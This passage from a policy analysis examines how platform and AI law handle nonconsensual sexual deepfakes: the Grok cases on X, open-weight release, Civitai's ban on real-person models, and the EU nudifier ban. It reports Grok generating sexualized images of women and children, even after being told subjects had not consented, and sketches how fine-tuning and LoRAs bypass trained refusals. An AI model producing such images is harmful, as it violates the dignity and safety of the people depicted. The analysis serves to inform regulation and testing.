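User numbers measure how many people a service could affect, but duties based on them start late. OpenAI's duties begin fifteen months after it reported a search audience far above the DSA's threshold. Computing power can be measured before anyone uses the model, so it suits a duty to assess risks before release.

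Training compute is a crude measure of danger. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in training as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With the same training data, a model with 120 billion parameters needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold, though the two might be almost equally useful to a criminal.

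Hacker and colleagues add that better training methods keep increasing what a model can do with the same computing power, and that the threshold is already being reviewed for possible revision. They think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They mainly object that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, when ordinary models can also do widespread damage through manipulation, discrimination and invented facts. How a company connects a model to other systems may matter more than the model's size.

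Neither measure works well for an API, where the provider may not know how many people use each app built on its model. A better rule would cover any model whose training passed a computing threshold or whose provider handled more than a set number of requests a month across all its customers. Providers already count requests for billing.

The duty to look for specific misuse could depend on what a product does rather than its size. An image service that edits photos of real people should have to guard against fake sexual images of them even if it has only 10,000 users and a small model, because one customer can do serious harm with it.

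### The Grok cases

Grok, the chatbot built into X, is a test case for applying these duties to an AI model. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and it undressed women and children in public replies. The research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women (Computer Weekly). The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualized images of children.

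Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of the risk of embedding a model in a large platform. A private image tool could have made the same pictures, but Grok also published them where strangers could see them and copy the idea.

The DSA's duties had applied to X for more than two years by then. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month used the chatbot by the end of that year.

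Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in its risk assessment because Grok was either part of X's service or a "related system". The same phrase will determine how much of ChatGPT belongs in OpenAI's assessment. If the Commission rules that X had to include Grok, OpenAI will find it harder to leave out the parts of ChatGPT that do not search the web.

According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026 to examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's features in the EU. It also extended an older investigation of X's recommendation algorithms. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that X must also produce a special risk assessment. In early December, Vergnolle still described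 the outcome as open.

Two weeks earlier, on 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, after contacting the company on 5 January. By 3 February, X said it had taken measures to address the problem (Ofcom (2026)). Ofcom then planned a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would examine X and Grok using Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026).

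Ofcom also said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although the act covers images that users share with each other on X, including those made with the same company's model. A chatbot falls outside the act altogether if it interacts with only one person, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography.

The UK's privacy regulator could go further because, as in *Russmedia*, privacy law covers some conduct that platform law does not. The regulator is separately investigating whether both X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards when they developed and released Grok.

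On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. Its evidence had shown that some accounts without age checks could still view pornography on X, and X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom made no finding on X's duties toward children and may return to them. It had not issued a provisional decision against X and promised another update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualized images when users said the subject had not consented, but does not make clear who tested this or when.

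The two cases suggest that risk duties are better at starting investigations than at preventing harm. X had to assess its risks every year, but the assessments failed because X chose what to include. A rule for AI models should therefore list the systems that an assessment must cover and require an outside test of any major new feature before release. A tester with a few photos of consenting adults could have found Grok's problem in an afternoon.

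The EU has since taken a more direct route by banning AI nudification tools, with effect from early December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not finished enforcing the DSA. The ban has the advantage of not depending on the quality of a company's risk report. But someone still has to detect violations, so the ban needs enforcement at least as much as the DSA does.

The other weakness is that enforcement is slow. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut off a service, but Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, says in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that an urgent order requires nearly as much evidence as a final one. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take temporary action in urgent cases, with safeguards. Such a power could have let Ofcom order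 X to switch off Grok's photo editing in January while it investigated. If Ofcom used the power carelessly, it could also shut down a lawful product because of a news report, so any such order should expire within weeks unless a court extends it.

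## What happens to these duties when model weights are released?

A regulator could order X to switch off Grok's photo editing because the feature ran on servers the company controlled. If the company had published the weights of its image model, the same order would have stopped only the company's own service. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model to undress people in photos.

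### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses its record of how people use the model. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one downloaded copy can produce thousands of pictures or none. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of downloadable image models, says it is unlikely that anyone will be able to count the sexual images people make with them.

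The developer also loses the power to suspend a user. Many developers attach a license that forbids certain uses. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, give the example of Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi whose license prohibits using it to harm minors. But to enforce a license, the developer has to find out who broke it and take that person to court.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. In August 2024, Runway, which had published the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other people had saved the files and soon uploaded a replacement. Hawkins and colleagues reported more than 3 million downloads of the model a month on the site around the start of 2025. The same problem affects safety fixes. An API provider can fix a flaw for every user overnight, while the developer of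 an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it, and those exploiting the flaw will keep the old one.

### Elena's picture in four arrangements

In the earlier example, Elena's coworker used an image service to make a fake nude picture of her. Her options depend on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who could receive her notice | Who could see the misuse | What they could stop |
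|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The developer | The developer | The account, and similar requests from other customers |
| An open model on a hosting company's servers | The hosting company | The hosting company, but not the developer | The account at that company |
| A fine-tuned copy on a sharing site | The site | The site sees the file and its description, but not the pictures people make with it | Further downloads from that site |
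| The coworker's own computer | Nobody who can act on the model | Only the coworker | Copies of the picture that he shares |

A hosting company that runs an open model has nearly all the powers of an API provider. The main difference is that the coworker can take his photo to another company that runs the same model. If ten companies offer the model, Elena may need all ten to act, and she probably doesn't know which one he used.

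The coworker could publish a tool for making pictures of Elena on a sharing site. He would train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that lets an existing model produce a new face or style without changing the original weights. According to guides that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, this takes as few as 20 photos, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which some home computers have. If he uploads the file under her name, Elena can send its address to the site, which can delete it, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can still use it.

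When he does everything on his own computer, no company sees any of it. Elena can go to the police or, if he shares the pictures, report them to the platforms where they appear. Private individuals are already targeted this way. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) quotes an anonymous 4chan poster who said he had made LoRAs of every girl he knew.

### Sharing sites as platforms

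Platform law fits a model-sharing site better than a model provider. Users upload files, the site stores them, and people can complain about a specific file, which the site can then delete. Under EU law, such a site looks like an ordinary host.

Deciding which files are illegal is harder. Gorwa and Veale explain that a model can be both content and a tool. They argue that if a simple prompt makes a model reproduce a text or picture from its training data, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed file of that material. The Munich court reasoned similarly about song lyrics.

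When a model is a tool, a site can judge it by what its maker intended, by what people are known to have done with it, or by what it could do. These tests correspond roughly to liability for intent, for knowledge and for any harm. A LoRA named after Elena and advertised with suggestive pictures fails the first test. A general model that draws realistic people passes the first but may fail the third. A site that applied the third test strictly might have little left to offer. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog found that seven of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% had any moderation.

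Hugging Face developed its removal rules partly in response to scandals. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's far-right politics board. He had already used the model to post over 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and no one-click demonstration, but the company later blocked it completely. Its 2023 rules let staff consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

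Hugging Face also restricts models that violate their licenses, which can lead to over-removal. In 2023 it took down a model that imitated the singing voice of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The stated reason was that the license of an underlying component prohibited political activities. Hugging Face said the rights holder had asked for the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there was official pressure behind the request. Satire of a head of state would be lawful in many countries. GitHub, a site for sharing software, had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 but left many of the projects concerned available in Europe.

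Sharing sites are also too small for the DSA's systemic-risk duties. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023, far below the threshold of 45 million. Gorwa and Veale point out that user counts are a poor measure for such sites, because a few developers download a model and then affect many people who never visit the site.

### What happened when Civitai banned real people

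Civitai, a site for sharing image models, offers the best evidence on whether removal works for models. Hawkins and colleagues found that at the end of 2024 it had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded about 15 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted individual women. Some of the people targeted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

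The study relied on names, tags and descriptions because the researchers did not want to generate deepfakes themselves. It therefore shows how many models people made of real individuals, but not how many nude images people generated with them. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had the tag "nude". The second figure probably understates sexual use, since Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid the word.

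On Civitai and Hugging Face, how actively a site enforced its rules seems to have mattered at least as much as their content. Civitai's rules at the time covered the pictures on its pages more clearly than what a model could produce. An uploader could illustrate a model of an actress with fully clothed pictures, and anyone who downloaded it could use it to make nude ones. Hugging Face had a stricter rule, which prohibited content published without the consent of the people it showed, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models there. They found no models on Civitai designed to produce realistic pictures of children. Civitai actively looked for those and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse material.

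In spring 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, about one in seven of the celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier. The others may have disappeared, or people may have kept them privately.

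Users also download models before sites remove them. Gorwa and Veale report that when Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user spent an hour downloading all the celebrity models on his list of favorites. A site that announces a ban weeks ahead may therefore cause a final rush of downloads.

Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in 4chan threads devoted to fake sexual images, and labeled most of them with software. Mentions of models, LoRAs and similar resources rose briefly in July and August. The researchers suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed this sharing onto the forum. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they cannot compare the forum before and after it. Greater forum activity over the summer could also have produced the increase.

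The comments show that people got around the ban using guides on text-sharing sites, which linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women. Users could download these by torrent, which exchanges files directly between computers without a central host, so no site could remove them for everyone. The ban still seems to have made the models harder to find. One poster complained about having to make private replacements and not being able to find LoRAs of two particular women.

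Only 0.4% of requests for a picture on the forum got a response, so people there had a strong reason to learn to make the images themselves. Of the 71 named users who began posting fakes during the study, 40 had first interacted with someone who shared instructions. Medeiros and colleagues propose targeting the people who share instructions. But they don't report how many users received the same help and never posted a fake, so the figure of 40 doesn't show that the teaching caused users to start posting.

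Civitai's ban probably deterred casual users more than determined ones. Someone who once typed an actress's name into a search box now has to find a forum, follow a guide and install a torrent program. The ban may matter less for Elena, who isn't famous, because her coworker would probably have had to train his own LoRA anyway.

### The EU's ban on nudifiers

A removal rule applies after someone has uploaded a harmful file or picture. The EU has now tried to prohibit the tools themselves. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amendment to the AI Act adopted on 8 July 2026, bans "nudifier" systems. The ban has applied since 2 December.

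The AI Act's new ban covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It prohibits selling such a system, putting it into service or using it (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

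A company does not break the law just because someone manages to misuse its product. As Cuatrecasas explains, the ban applies to a provider in two situations:

- It intended the system to make such images.
- The system's design or training makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider has not taken reasonable technical measures to prevent them.

An app that advertises "undress anyone" falls into the first group, and a general image model could fall into the second. This goes further than the removal duty in the Take It Down Act.

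The ban is much clearer for an API than for published weights. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists safeguards that the law's recitals mention, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, moderating prompts, and using classifiers to check requests and outputs. Only the first two change the weights. The others are separate programs, and someone who downloads the model can run it without them. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's trained refusals or add back what the developer filtered out.

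Whether a developer is responsible after such changes may depend on how much work the changes took. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an alert about the political agreement behind the law, describes the foreseeable result as one that users can reproduce "without significant technical modification". The developer of the original model is probably not responsible if a 15-minute LoRA counts as significant, but otherwise almost any capable open image model could fall under the ban. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

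The ban also has gaps for sharing sites and private users. It applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when further parts, such as an interface, are added. The ban may therefore not cover a LoRA file on a sharing site, though it does cover a website that lets visitors use the file. The act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, nonprofessional purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. Elena's coworker could probably rely on that exemption if he worked alone at home, although criminal law might still apply to him.

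In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the EU to close part of this gap by extending the ban to the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Their figure of one in six women members includes weaker associations, such as pages that put a politician's portrait next to a nudifier app. They found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. They write that most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU.

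That makes enforcement against the companies whose services these tools rely on important. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the DSA how they keep nudifier apps off their services. It did not mention a model-sharing site in its announcement. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudifier websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. A company that cuts off such a site can stop it quickly, though the operator may find another supplier.

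American states have mostly punished the people who make or share the images. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found only five that explicitly cover technology companies. Tennessee's law applies to tools designed to make such material, whereas Arkansas's applies to the developer of a tool that someone has used to make it, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. An open-weight developer with a general image model would face a much greater risk of liability under the Arkansas law.

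### What the AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act exempts systems under free and open-source licenses from many of its rules, but not from its prohibitions, which now include the nudifier ban. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

The provider of such a model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 drops both requirements if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source license. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

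This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the act presumes of any model above its computing threshold. Under Article 55, providers of these models, open or closed, must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents. Once an open model is released, its provider has to rely on outsiders to learn about incidents on other people's computers.

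Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

That threshold is far too high to cover the people who make deepfake models. A powerful home graphics card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 15 minutes of training takes about 10¹⁷. If training the original model took 10²⁴ operations, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²³, or more than three million times as much. The rule makes sense for its own purpose, since a hobbyist who teaches a model to paint like Monet should not have to file reports with the EU. But it measures how much computation a modification takes, and even a small modification can seriously harm a particular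 person.

### Exempt open models or treat them the same?

One argument for exempting open models from monitoring duties is that developers can't record requests or suspend users when other people run the weights themselves. If a law required every provider to do both, the developer of an open-weight model could comply only by not publishing the weights, so a duty that appears neutral would in effect ban open-weight releases.

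A ban on open-weight models would have drawbacks. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can examine the weights, and a small business can adapt a model to its own products without asking permission. If only closed models were legal, these users would depend on a few large companies that could raise prices, change the model or read what they typed. A national ban would also leave existing copies and foreign models in circulation.

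Opponents of an exemption can reply that it rewards developers for giving up control. Suppose two companies train equally capable image models. One spends $5 million a year monitoring its API, while the other publishes its weights and has no monitoring duty. The second company has lower costs because it cannot see the harm its model does. Users whom the first company bans can download the second's model, so the first company's monitoring protects fewer people than someone reading its records would think.

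A company that depends on API fees would lose customers if it gave away its model's weights, so it is unlikely to do so just to save $5 million. The exemption is more tempting for a company that earns its money elsewhere, for example by selling chips or cloud computing, and for a start-up that wants attention.

The forum data offer some support for the fear that misuse moves to open models. Tools for making images independently accounted for 75% of requests for resources on 4chan, and 89.7% of reactions to shared LoRAs were positive, while 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudify products were negative. But of the two general-purpose models that Medeiros and colleagues single out, Grok, a closed service, received 12.9% of model mentions and Stable Diffusion received 11.7%. People readily used a closed model when its safeguards were weak. The researchers also chose a forum that attracts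 technically skilled users, who are more likely to run their own models.

The argument also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If they are years behind, monitoring closed models covers the most dangerous abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That average is based on general benchmarks, and the gap may be different for a particular dangerous skill. For fake nudes, the gap hardly matters because open models have been good enough to make them for years.

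A new open release can make existing misuse easier even when older models are already available. The German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model, in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44.3% of the new Flux LoRAs on the site were deepfake models. Some of that growth might have happened anyway as the site became more popular, but the timing suggests that the release contributed.

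Both sides are partly right because they have different duties in mind. An open-weight developer can't monitor users, so a duty to monitor them is either pointless or amounts to a ban on releasing weights. But the developer can test the model and choose its training data before release, and there is no good reason to exempt it from duties covering those steps. A company that later runs the model for customers can monitor them, even if another company trained the model.

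### Staged release, tests and duties on hosts

A developer could offer a model through an API first and publish the weights later. OpenAI did something similar with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing larger versions over nine months while it looked for misuse. A company with an image model could use the delay to see what its customers request and retrain the model before losing control of it.

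Staged release is most useful for models well ahead of other open models, because delaying the release of the weights achieves less if a competitor publishes an equally good model within three months. API use during the delay also doesn't show what people will do after they fine-tune the model, since API customers work with the developer's filters in place.

Developers cannot withdraw a model once its weights are released, so testing before release has to make up for this. Testers should attack the model as a determined user would. For the image model, that could mean giving them 20 photos of a consenting adult, one graphics card and an afternoon, then checking whether they can make it produce nudes. Testing only the original model would miss the easiest way around its safeguards, which is to modify the model.

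If every good image model failed this test, requiring a pass would ban them all. A more practical rule might require developers to publish the result and show that they had removed known abuse images and unnecessary nudity from the training data. Filtering may work better for knowledge that hobbyists can't easily put back, such as detailed data on dangerous viruses, which is harder to find than nude pictures.

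Duties on hosts would bring back some of the control that developers lose when they release weights. A company that runs an open model on its servers could have the same duties as an API provider of similar size, including duties to provide a channel for notices and check for repeated abuse. Otherwise, a customer banned by one company could move to another that runs a similar model without any checks.

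For sharing sites, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring proof of consent before hosting a model of a real person, and banning persistent uploaders. Bans could help because, of the 2,804 users who had uploaded celebrity models to Civitai, 1,407 had uploaded an average of more than 23 each, including one who had uploaded 975. The rest had uploaded only one each. Users paid the makers of these models only about $1,500 in total, so cutting off that money would probably deter few of them.

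Sites could also share digital fingerprints of the models they remove. With Civitai's fingerprints, Hugging Face could have checked each upload for exact copies of the files Civitai had banned. A small change to a file would defeat an exact match, but many people moving thousands of models in a hurry would not bother to alter each one.

These duties could also lead sites to remove lawful software. In 2020 the American recording industry complained to GitHub about youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub removed it, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints. A smaller site might have left the program offline. A rule limited to models that depict identifiable people, with an appeal for uploaders who have consent, would put less lawful software at risk than a general duty to remove dangerous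 tools.

None of these measures would affect a model already on the coworker's computer. Tennessee's and Arkansas's laws on tools would not help Elena identify him either. She would need evidence from the pictures, the people he sent them to, or from his computer if the police had grounds to search it.
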